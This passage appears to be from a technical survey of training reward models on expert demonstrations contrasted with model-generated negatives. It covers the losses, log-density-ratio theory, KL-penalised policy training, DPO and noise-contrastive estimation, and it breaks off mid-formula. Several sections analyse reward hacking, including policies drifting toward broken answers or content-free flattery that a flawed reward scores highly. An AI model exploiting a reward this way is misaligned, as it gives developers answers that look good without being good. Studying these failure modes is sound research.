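# Choosing negative samples when a reward model is trained on demonstrations against model outputs

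## How demonstrations and model outputs become a reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores in post-training, when they adjust a model that has learned to predict text so that it gives the answers people want. Reward models are usually trained on preference data, in which people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model is trained to score the marked response higher. Collecting these marks costs money, and annotators often disagree. Many fields, however, already have plenty of good written answers. Such an answer is called a demonstration, and the person or stronger language model that wrote it is the demonstrator.

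Several research groups have trained reward models on demonstrations without preference labels. They have a language model answer the same prompts, then train the reward model to score those answers, called negatives, below the demonstrations. The choice of language model affects what the reward model learns.

The negatives are necessary because a demonstration shows a good answer without showing what it is better than. In an example from *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), the prompt is "What is the color of the sky?" and the demonstration is "The color of the sky is blue". A reward model could fit this example perfectly by giving the same score to every string of English words. It could also reward length, or repeating the words of the question. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical tutorial, treats a demonstration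 as a choice from a menu, and notes that its model for inferring a reward from choices assumes the whole menu is known. For a written answer, the menu is every text the expert could have produced, but the data set contains only one of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to use demonstrations, avoids the difficulty because it needs no reward. It trains the model to imitate the demonstration by raising the probability the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) observe in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that SFT produces no explicit objective that one could inspect or use to choose between new answers.

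### Building a contrast pair

The policy is the language model being trained. The base model is the policy before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations, and the SFT model is the policy after it. In several experiments, the base model is a chat model that its developer had already tuned. The generator is the model that generates the negatives, which may be the base model, the SFT model, the current policy, or an unrelated model.

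In the pair for the prompt about the sky, the demonstration is the positive. The negative is one response sampled from the generator for the same prompt, such as "Blue, mostly, though it turns red at dusk." Nobody has to read either answer, so the procedure scales easily. For example, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations from GPT-5-Chat for 200,000 chat prompts and used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as generators.

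Of the two answers about the sky, one restates the question, and the other hedges and adds a fact about dusk. The label doesn't show which of these differences matters, so the reward model may learn to score answers by any of them.

This approach comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward under which an expert's behaviour is near-optimal. Its adversarial form, generative adversarial imitation learning (2016), trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. Researchers applied this method to text within a few years.

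Every pair rests on the assumption that the demonstration is the better answer. Zeng and colleagues state this explicitly. Because they have only demonstrations to learn from, they always label the demonstration as preferred and the model's response as rejected, which they consider reasonable as long as the expert data are of high quality. The assumption will seldom be wrong when the expert is careful and the generator is weak.

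The assumption that demonstrations are better than model outputs failed in an experiment by Sun and van der Schaar. They had GPT-4 write harmless replies to prompts from a public data set of conversations and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on those replies. Publicly available reward models from other groups then scored the fine-tuned GPT-2 higher than GPT-4. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 refused or filtered some of the harmful test prompts. Still, if GPT-4's answers had been labeled as better than the fine-tuned model's outputs, many of the labels would have been wrong according to those scores. The labels would still correctly record who wrote each reply, so a reward model trained on them would learn to recognize authorship rather than quality.

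Besides being misled by pairs in the wrong order, a learned reward can inherit systematic errors from the demonstrations themselves, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns. No choice of negatives is likely to fix an error that every demonstration shares.

### Two losses

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the demonstration, $y^-$ for the negative and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability that the first response wins:

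$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over pairs:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

If the two responses get equal scores, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the demonstration scores two points higher than the negative and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore raises the demonstration's score and lowers the negative's. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding a hundred points to both changes nothing, and a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero.

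Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives the value of each option with some random noise. In a contrast pair, the procedure fixes the winner in advance and no person judges the options, so the formula is only a convenient loss.

The logistic classification loss, or cross-entropy loss, looks at one response at a time. The network outputs $D(x,y)$, its estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration, and training minimises

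$$L_{\text{class}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y^+)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

The first term penalises the reward model for giving a demonstration a low probability of being one, and the second penalises it for giving a negative a high probability. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss in nearly its simplest form. A language model, called the judge, receives a prompt and an answer and outputs a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The reward is the probability it assigns to A.

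Other researchers transform that probability before using it. Wiliński and colleagues take its logarithm, $\log D$, while Sun and van der Schaar take the logit, $\log D - \log(1-D)$. All three versions rank responses in the same order but space them differently. Moving from $D = 0.90$ to $D = 0.99$ adds 0.09 to the probability and 2.4 to the logit. Bou and colleagues chose the bare probability because it kept training stable; the logit has no upper limit and can make the estimates used to update the policy very noisy.

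With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two losses also rank responses in the same order, by the log-density ratio (the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of giving a response divided by the generator's). In practice the choice of loss can matter. When Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against each kind of reward, the Bradley–Terry version scored 48.9 on their main test, as judged by GPT-4o, and the classification version scored 47.9. Plain fine-tuning on the demonstrations scored 47.5, so most of the Bradley–Terry version's 1.4-point gain depended on the loss.

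Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) had a related difficulty in *Escaping the Verifier* with a critic that judged single answers. As the policy came close to the expert, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. They switched to a critic that sees both answers side by side and can declare a tie, which also weakens the assumption that the demonstration is always better. However, Bou and colleagues got good results from the single-answer loss with a separate judge, which they could make larger than the policy. They skipped updates to the judge whenever it became too accurate. There is evidence for using pairs, but it comes from particular model sizes and training recipes.

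### Three uses of the reward

The simplest way to use the reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Wiliński and colleagues tried this with small classifiers, one for adult readers and one for children. Each classifier scores a response from eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions and the length. A randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen model output 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when the classifiers picked the best of 16 answers, the pick beat another randomly chosen candidate in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner.

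Low variety among the 16 answers probably explains part of the gap. The tasks also differ, because training teaches the classifier to tell the demonstrator from the generator, whereas best-of-N needs it to rank answers that all come from one model. A reward model can do well at the first task and still be of little use for the second.

A second use is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers, receives scores and shifts its probabilities towards answers that scored well. Left alone, this invites reward hacking: the policy finds a way to raise its score that does not improve its answers. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the SFT model. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

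$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point. The optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. When the penalty is weak, a small error in the reward can therefore make the policy choose one answer over the other almost every time.

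The closed form gives a more formal reason for using negatives. Cai and colleagues look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under $\pi^*$. Moving toward that reward means raising the scores of expert answers and lowering the scores of answers sampled from the optimal policy. The second change comes from $Z(x)$, which prevents the fit from improving indefinitely by raising every score, because a demonstration gains only relative to what the policy would otherwise say. Nobody can sample from the exact optimal policy, so Cai and colleagues sample from the policy being trained instead.

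Reinforcement learning on such a reward can improve a model more than fine-tuning on the same demonstrations alone. Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter chat model on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, and the fine-tuned model beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training against the learned reward, which they refitted as the policy changed, raised this to 85.8% with no new demonstrations. One language model judged all the comparisons, so some of the gain may come from the judge's bias toward a certain style. The same procedure reached only 72.1% when it started from the chat model without fine-tuning.

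The remaining use does away with the reward network. Solve the closed form for the reward and one gets

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\Big].$$

This implicit reward is high when the policy makes a response much more likely than the reference model does. The two $Z(x)$ terms cancel in a contrast pair, so direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on such pairs. Self-play fine-tuning applies the same idea in rounds, with negatives from the previous version of the policy.

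DPO takes less compute, since it needs neither a second network nor fresh samples during training, but it gives less control over the trained policy. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers, where the reference model never gives the third and the only training pair ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss is minimized once the second answer has probability zero, even if the policy moves most of its probability to the third, which never appears in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot produce this result, because $\pi^*$ gives no probability to an answer that the reference model never gives. In the experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, DPO reached 82.0% when it started from the SFT model, not far behind the explicit reward, but 46.9% when it started from the original chat model, no better than that model without training.

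### What remains to be decided

Neither loss specifies where $y^-$ comes from. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the choice of which distribution of model responses to train the learned reward on as a separate question. In practice, this choice involves three decisions.

The first choice is which model generates the negatives. Chi and colleagues use the policy itself, while Sun and van der Schaar compare the base model with the SFT model. The second is how hard the negatives should be to tell from demonstrations. Garbled text is easy to reject and may teach the reward model little beyond fluency, whereas a near-copy of the expert's answer may leave it only quirks of wording to learn from. The third is when to replace the negatives. Frozen negatives are sampled once, before policy training starts, while refreshed negatives are sampled from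 the policy as it changes. Wiliński and colleagues combine the two, giving equal weight to the initial data and a store of recent outputs.

These decisions are hard to study separately. Refreshing the negatives from an improving policy also changes the generator and tends to make the negatives harder, so any of these three changes could explain a gain.

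## Theory: the reward measures a difference from the negatives

With unlimited contrast pairs and a flexible enough network, a reward model's score for a response equals the log of the ratio of its density under the demonstrations to its density under the generator that produces the negatives, plus a constant for each prompt. The formula has no term for quality, and because it depends on the generator, changing the generator changes the reward even if the demonstrations, loss and network stay the same.

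### Where the ratio comes from

Write $p(y|x)$ for the demonstrator's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y|x)$ for the generator's. For the classification loss, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, treat each response separately. A response adds $-p\log D - q\log(1-D)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y|x)+q(y|x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}.$$

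The best $D$ for a response $y$ is the fraction of its copies in the training data that came from the demonstrator. If a response appears seven times among the demonstrations for each time it appears among the negatives, $D^*$ is 7/8 and the logit is $\log 7$, or about 1.95.

The Bradley–Terry loss leads to the same place. Take two responses $a$ and $b$ to one prompt. They can form a pair in two ways: the demonstrator wrote $a$ and the generator wrote $b$, with probability $p(a)q(b)$, or the reverse, with probability $p(b)q(a)$. The loss is smallest when the model's predicted chance that $a$ wins equals the actual share of such pairs in which $a$ is the demonstration:

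$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b)+p(b)\,q(a)}.$$

Taking the logit of both sides gives

$$r(a)-r(b) = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}.$$

The score $r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + c(x)$ meets this condition for every pair at once, so no other function can achieve a lower loss. The constant $c(x)$ can take any value because the pairwise loss never compares answers to different prompts. In the classification loss, $c(x)$ is zero when there are as many negatives as demonstrations, and $-\log 3$ when there are three negatives per demonstration.

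The constant cancels when we compare answers to the same prompt, as the $\log Z(x)$ term does in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), so it does no harm in best-of-N or in policy training with a KL penalty. But the same score can mean different things on different prompts, so a single threshold may not filter a mixed data set consistently.

In ordinary preference data, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some hidden quality score, the best reward is that score, whichever models wrote the answers. A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that if the preferences do not fit the model, the best reward depends on the distribution that supplied the answers. Contrast pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the derivation shows, but the reward still depends on the generator because authorship determines the label.

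The ratio does measure quality in one case, when the demonstrator is itself a language model that its developer trained from the generator by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The implicit-reward formula then applies to the demonstrator, and the log-density ratio equals the reward its developer used, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) uses the token-by-token version of this identity to justify treating a teacher's shift away from its own starting checkpoint as a signal of improvement. The identity doesn't apply to human demonstrators, who have no starting checkpoint, or to most model demonstrators, because the generator is usually unrelated to the model that wrote the demonstrations.

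### Good, flat and broken answers

A small example shows how much the reward depends on the generator. Suppose every answer to a prompt is good, flat (correct but dull) or broken (cut off or garbled). The demonstrator gives good answers 70% of the time, flat ones 28% and broken ones 2%, since even careful experts sometimes paste in an incomplete file. The table gives the best possible reward for four sources of negatives, with the constant set to zero.

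| Source of the negatives | Probabilities (good, flat, broken) | Reward, good | Reward, flat | Reward, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.95 | −0.36 | −3.22 |
| SFT model | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.34 | −0.47 | −0.92 |
| Later policy | 0.60, 0.399, 0.001 | 0.15 | −0.35 | 3.00 |
| Half later policy, half base model | 0.35, 0.3995, 0.2505 | 0.69 | −0.36 | −2.53 |

With negatives from the base model, the reward mostly penalizes broken answers, which the base model gives half the time. Negatives from the SFT model leave the answers in the same order but shrink the range of their rewards from 5.2 points to 1.3.

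In the third row, the policy has almost stopped giving broken answers, and broken answers now score highest. The reward model has fitted the training pairs correctly. The policy gives broken answers one twentieth as often as the demonstrator does, so the demonstrator wrote 20 out of every 21 broken answers in the pairs. A broken answer is therefore strong evidence that the demonstrator wrote it. A policy that maximised this reward with no penalty would give only broken answers.

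A developer watching summary statistics could easily miss the reversal. Given equal numbers of demonstrations and negatives, the best possible classifier would be right 80% of the time when the negatives come from the base model, 60% when they come from the SFT model and 56% when they come from the later policy. The later policy's answers earn an average reward of −0.05. The 56% accuracy and the −0.05 average correctly suggest that this policy has nearly caught up with the demonstrator, but a developer could not infer the score of 3.00 from either.

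Bounding the reward shrinks the reversal but doesn't remove it. If the reward is the probability $D$ itself, which Bou and colleagues use, the third row becomes 0.54, 0.41 and 0.95.

Mixing in old negatives restores the order. In the last row, half the negatives come from the later policy and half from the base model, so broken answers are again common among them. The gap between good and flat answers also grows from 0.50 to 1.05. The reward no longer moves the policy back up to the demonstrator's 2% of broken answers, but few developers would want it to. The same arithmetic is one argument for persistent negatives, which are outputs from earlier models kept in the reward model's training data.

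### What policy training does with the ratio

Putting the log-density ratio into the closed form for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the negatives come from the reference model, so that $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta = 1$, the reference model cancels and the optimal policy is the demonstrator, $\pi^* = p$. This holds however poor the reference model is, as long as it assigns nonzero probability to every answer the demonstrator gives.

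*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match a stronger teacher's probabilities $p$ for each token. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of any third model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ turns that objective into reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and a KL penalty of weight 1. Because the teacher's probabilities are available, the paper computes the ratio directly, without training a reward model. Its results are therefore evidence about the effect of an exact ratio in policy training, but they provide little evidence about how well a network can estimate one.

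With any other weight, or with a generator that differs from the reference model, the target no longer matches the demonstrator. The next table shows this for the same three kinds of answer.

| Reference model | Negatives from | $\beta$ | Good | Flat | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Base | Base | 0.5 | 96.1% | 3.8% | 0.02% |
| SFT | SFT | 0.5 | 84.3% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
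| SFT | Base | 1 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.05% |
| Base | SFT | 1 | 23.8% | 42.3% | 34.0% |
| SFT | Later policy | 1 | 30.7% | 16.6% | 52.7% |

At $\beta = 0.5$ with matched models, the target is proportional to $p^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the policy moves from the reference model toward the demonstrator and past it. This is an improvement in this example because the demonstrator gives more good answers and fewer broken ones than either model. Yang and colleagues found the same in practice. They trained one model against several specialist teachers, each made from that model by reinforcement learning in one field, and scaled the reward up beyond the weight that reproduces the teacher. The student beat all of its teachers in mathematics and coding. When they scaled the reward down, the student's accuracy and answer length fell between those of the reference model and the teacher.

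Whether overshooting helps depends on its direction. If the later policy from the first table is both generator and reference model, the target at $\beta = 1$ is the demonstrator again, with 2% broken answers. At $\beta = 0.5$ the share of broken answers rises to 28%, because the formula squares a twentyfold ratio. Fang and colleagues prove a related result for distillation, that a fixed scaling factor can put substantial probability on tokens the teacher rarely produces, even when the errors in the ratio are small on average. They suggest this may be one reason why answers grow longer under stronger scaling. Their solution is to cap how far the target may move from the teacher at each token. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 47.2% on three mathematics competitions, 9.5 points above the best competing method. But they also changed the training loss and the direction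 of the overshoot, so the cap explains only part of the gain.

In the fourth row of the table, the policy overshoots at a weight of 1. The reward measures the whole difference between the base model and the demonstrator, but the policy starts from the SFT model, which has already closed much of that gap. In the fifth row the base and SFT models swap roles, and the policy falls far short. In the last row the reference model is the SFT model and the negatives come from the later policy, and more than half of the optimal policy's answers are broken. This mismatch can easily happen by accident if someone refreshes the negatives until late in training, saves the reward model, and then uses it to train a fresh copy of the SFT model.

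The choice of reference for the ratio also matters when both candidates are reasonable. Yang and colleagues trained a small student to learn from a large teacher, and compared using the student's own starting model as the reference with using the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. The earlier teacher gave better results once they scaled the reward up, probably because the ratio then isolates what reinforcement learning added to the teacher. Using the student's starting model mixes in every difference between a large model and a small one. By analogy, negatives from an earlier version of the demonstrator might teach a reward model more about quality than negatives from the policy would, though few developers can get such a version.

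All of this assumes that the reward is the logit. Wiliński and colleagues instead use $\log D$, which at $\beta = 1$ with matched base models gives a policy with 32% good answers. The bare probability $D$ gives only 18%, compared with 10% for the base model. Both rewards need a weaker penalty, and in this example no single penalty weight makes either reproduce the demonstrator exactly.

### Refreshed negatives and the vanishing reward

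When the developer keeps redrawing the negatives from the current policy, $q$ follows $\pi$. Damani and colleagues show that the policy's average logit reward is then minus the KL divergence from the policy to the demonstrator. This average reaches its maximum, zero, only when the policy matches the demonstrator. Other transformations of $D$ correspond to other measures of distance between the two distributions, which are also smallest when the policy and the demonstrator agree. For example, the untransformed probability corresponds to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence.

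Adding a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model changes where this process comes to rest. The policy now minimises its divergence from the demonstrator plus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model, and the solution is a compromise:

$$\pi \propto p^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\;\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

With refreshed negatives, $\beta = 1$ and the SFT model as the reference, the policy settles at 60% good, 36% flat and 3% broken answers. With frozen negatives from the SFT model, it would match the demonstrator at the same $\beta$. The same penalty therefore restricts the policy more when negatives are refreshed, so an experiment that runs both methods at a single $\beta$ also compares two different targets. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained with refreshed negatives comes close to the demonstrator, with 68% good answers.

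Without a penalty, successful training makes the reward uninformative. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the best classifier outputs one half for every answer, so every logit is zero. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives this as the reason the classifier from generative adversarial imitation learning is unsuitable as a reward. If a developer tried to train a new model with that classifier, it would score garbled text and expert text alike. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also notes that the classifier cannot train a policy from scratch at convergence. This matters only to developers who want to keep the reward model, whether for best-of-N, for training a later model or for inspection.

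### Adding the generator back

A language model can compute the probability of any text it might write by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. A developer with access to the generator can therefore calculate $\log q$ and add it to the logit to get $\log p$. In the example, with negatives from the base model, the reward for a broken answer is −3.22 and the log probability that the model gives one is −0.69. These add up to −3.91, the logarithm of 0.02. With negatives from the later policy, the two numbers are 3.00 and −6.91, which have the same sum. Good and flat answers come out at −0.36 and −1.27 with either generator.

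Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, build the correction into the classifier. A network computes a score $f(x,y)$, and the classifier's output is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x,y)}}{e^{f(x,y)} + q(y|x)} = \sigma\big(f(x,y) - \log q(y|x)\big).$$

The generator's known log-probability, $\log q$, enters the logit as a fixed number, so the network only has to learn the remaining term, $f$. The loss is smallest at $f = \log p$, which does not depend on the generator. Finn and colleagues expected this independence to make training more stable, because the network's target would no longer change with every policy update. The policy still receives the logit, $f - \log q$, during training, and the developer keeps $f$ afterwards.

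To recover the demonstrator from the corrected score $f$, policy training needs an entropy term instead of the usual KL penalty. Finn and colleagues start from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator gives each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so $\log p$ is the reward up to a constant for each prompt. A policy that maximises $f$ plus its own entropy (a measure of how varied its answers are) then recovers the demonstrator. Without the entropy term, the policy collapses onto the demonstrator's single most probable answer. With the usual KL penalty at weight 1, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p$, which counts the reference model's probabilities a second time.

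Fu and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and tested it on simulated robots. Scoring whole sequences of actions at once worked badly because the classifier overfitted and its estimates were noisy. On a four-legged robot, whole-sequence scoring reached 461 points, compared with 1,239 for scoring one action at a time and 1,538 for the expert. They also tested whether the learned reward could be reused by disabling two of the robot's legs and training a new policy on the old reward. The new policy learned to crawl and scored 130. The policy from generative adversarial imitation learning, carried over unchanged, scored −59, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. To make the reward reusable, Fu and colleagues had to make it depend only on the robot's situation, not its actions, in addition to applying the correction. A reward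 that depended on actions mostly taught the new policy to copy the old movements.

How much of this carries over to text is uncertain. The failure that Fu and colleagues repaired, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes, comes from a change in how the environment responds to actions. Text doesn't have this problem, because writing a token always has the same effect. But text also has no obvious counterpart to a reward that depends only on the situation. Scoring step by step does carry over, since *AIRL-S* (2025) applies the logit reward to single steps of a model's reasoning, using the model's own correct solutions in place of demonstrations.

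Scoring whole responses with the correction makes the classifier sensitive to small relative errors in $f$. If the generator gives a 300-token answer an average log-probability of −1 per token, the classifier depends on the difference between $f$ and −300. An error of 1% in $f$ then shifts that difference by 3 points and the odds by a factor of 20. The correction also can't be used when the generator is a closed model whose probabilities aren't available, and a mixture of generators requires the probability of each answer under all of them.

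Finn and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that a developer who can compute the generator's probabilities could simply train that model on the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, as SFT does, and the SFT model's log-probabilities would already estimate $\log p$. They reply that a model too small to reproduce the whole range of expert answers will, under maximum likelihood, spread probability over the gaps between them and produce text no expert would write. A separate score can be more flexible than the policy, and a policy trained on it concentrates on answers that look expert, though its answers are less varied. This is a reason to learn a reward, but a weaker reason to prefer the corrected reward to the plain ratio, since either one can train a policy.

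### Where real reward models depart from the formula

The derivation requires the probability of each answer, but a data set usually holds only one demonstration per prompt, and two long answers are almost never identical. A network large enough to memorise its training pairs can therefore score every demonstration above every negative. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the gap widens without limit, so the scores depend on the regularisation and on when training stops. The reward model can also be undertrained. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single reward-model update per policy update causes this, and the reward is then noisy and easier to exploit. The paper's method makes several updates per step and clips extreme rewards.

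The estimate is weakest for rare answers. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the demonstrator would supply about 20 broken answers, while the later policy would supply one on average and would have a 37% chance of supplying none. If it supplied none, the ratio in the sample would be infinite. The variance of such estimates is one consideration in choosing a generator.

If a network uses only certain features of an answer, the best it can estimate is a different ratio, the frequency of those features among demonstrations relative to negatives. In the example, a reward model that couldn't distinguish good answers from flat ones would give both a score of 0.67 against the base model, so policy training would not favor the good ones. Wiliński and colleagues work out that their eight-feature classifier can detect only differences in the averages of the features, of their squares and of their pairwise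 products. Once the policy matches the demonstrations on those averages, the classifier does no better than chance, however different the texts are in other ways.

Large networks also miss some differences between demonstrations and negatives. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty programs, using human repairs as demonstrations. About half the model's own repairs failed their tests, so an ideal ratio would have rewarded correctness strongly. When the classifier's score was the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy did not improve. The size of an edit is easier to detect than its correctness, which requires working out what the program does.

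The formula also doesn't determine the reward for answers that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the negatives. One example could be a fourth kind of answer, fluent flattery with no content. No term in either loss contains its score, so the score depends on the network's other training and may be high. Best-of-N will seldom encounter such an answer if the generator doesn't produce it. Reinforcement learning can raise its probability step by step once the policy has found it. The KL penalty slows this down, but the reward model can only learn to score flattery below a demonstration after someone has added examples of it to the negatives.

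## Theory: which negatives teach the most per sample

A reward model would learn the log-density ratio exactly from unlimited pairs, but from a few thousand it learns only an estimate. For the same number of pairs, that estimate can be much more accurate with one generator of negatives than with another. Statisticians have studied nearly the same problem since 2010 in noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise.

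### Learning a distribution from noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced the method in *Noise-contrastive estimation* for models that give each possible image or sentence a positive number rather than a probability. Turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing them by their sum over every possible image or sentence, which usually has too many terms to compute. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the parameters that make the data most probable. It can't treat the sum as one more parameter, because a smaller sum always makes the data look more probable.

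Noise-contrastive estimation avoids the problem by adding a second set of samples. The statistician picks a noise distribution $q$ with known probabilities, draws $\nu$ noise samples for every data point, and trains a classifier with the logistic loss. The classifier's logit has a fixed form:

$$F_\theta(y) = \log p_\theta(y) - \log q(y) - \log \nu.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model, including its current guess at the sum. If the guess is too small, noise samples look like data and the loss goes up. The loss is lowest when $p_\theta$ matches the distribution of the data. Each part has a counterpart in reward learning:

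| Noise-contrastive estimation | Reward learning from demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Data points | Demonstrations |
| Noise samples | Negatives from the generator |
| Noise samples per data point, $\nu$ | Negatives per demonstration |
| The classifier's logit | The reward |
| The model's log-probability | The reward plus the generator's log-probability |
| The unknown normalising sum | The unknown constant for each prompt |

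Finn and colleagues' corrected classifier subtracts the generator's log-probability inside the logit, which makes it noise-contrastive estimation with the generator as the noise distribution. SPACE, a self-play method for language models, also uses this loss. Most reward models trained on contrast pairs omit the generator's log-probability, so the network has to learn the whole logit.

### How the noise affects the error

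Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) studied the choice of noise in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*. They start from an earlier formula for the mean squared error of the fitted parameters when the samples are many. With a single parameter $\theta$ and $T$ samples in total, counting data and noise together, it is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\nu+1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{I} - \frac{\nu+1}{\nu}\,\frac{m^2}{I^2}\right), \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[g^2(1-D)\big], \qquad m = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[g\,(1-D)\big].$$

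$D$ is the best classifier's probability that a sample is data. The Fisher score $g$ is the derivative of $\log p_\theta(y)$ with respect to $\theta$, so it measures how strongly the probability of $y$ responds to a small change in $\theta$. The error is small when $I$ is large. A data point adds a lot to $I$ if the classifier is unsure about it and $p_\theta(y)$ depends strongly on $\theta$. The term with $m$ corrects for fixing the numbers of data points and noise samples in advance.

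If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the formula reduces to a constant times $(\nu+1)^2/(\nu T)$. For a fixed total $T$, the error is lowest with equal numbers of data and noise samples, and using three noise samples per data point raises it by a third. Chehab and colleagues fix the total because they assume that data are plentiful and computing time is limited.

In reward learning, demonstrations are usually scarce and negatives take only computing time to generate, so the useful comparison is with maximum likelihood on the same demonstrations. With $\nu$ negatives per demonstration, the error is $1 + 1/\nu$ times as large as with maximum likelihood. This factor is 2 with one negative, 1.33 with three and 1.1 with ten, so most of the benefit comes from the first few negatives.

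More negatives also help when the generator differs from the demonstrator. According to Gutmann's slides *NCE and its Generalizations*, the method approaches the accuracy of maximum likelihood as $\nu$ grows, provided the noise can produce anything the data can. But getting close to that accuracy takes many more samples when the generator is far from the demonstrator. If the data and noise are normal distributions with variance 1 and means one unit apart, the error in excess of maximum likelihood at large $\nu$ is about 5.4 times what it would be if the noise matched the data.

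### The best noise is usually not the data

The conventional choice is noise that matches the data. The argument, from generative adversarial networks, is that the classifier learns most from the hardest task, and that the task is hardest when noise and data are indistinguishable. Chehab and colleagues show that matching the data is generally wrong for estimating a parameter. But in their second paper, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen (2023) find that it is right when only the normalising sum is unknown.

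They could not minimise the error formula in general, so they solved limiting cases. When almost all samples are noise, or when the noise is already very close to the data, the best noise distribution is

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\,\|I_F^{-1} g(y)\|,$$

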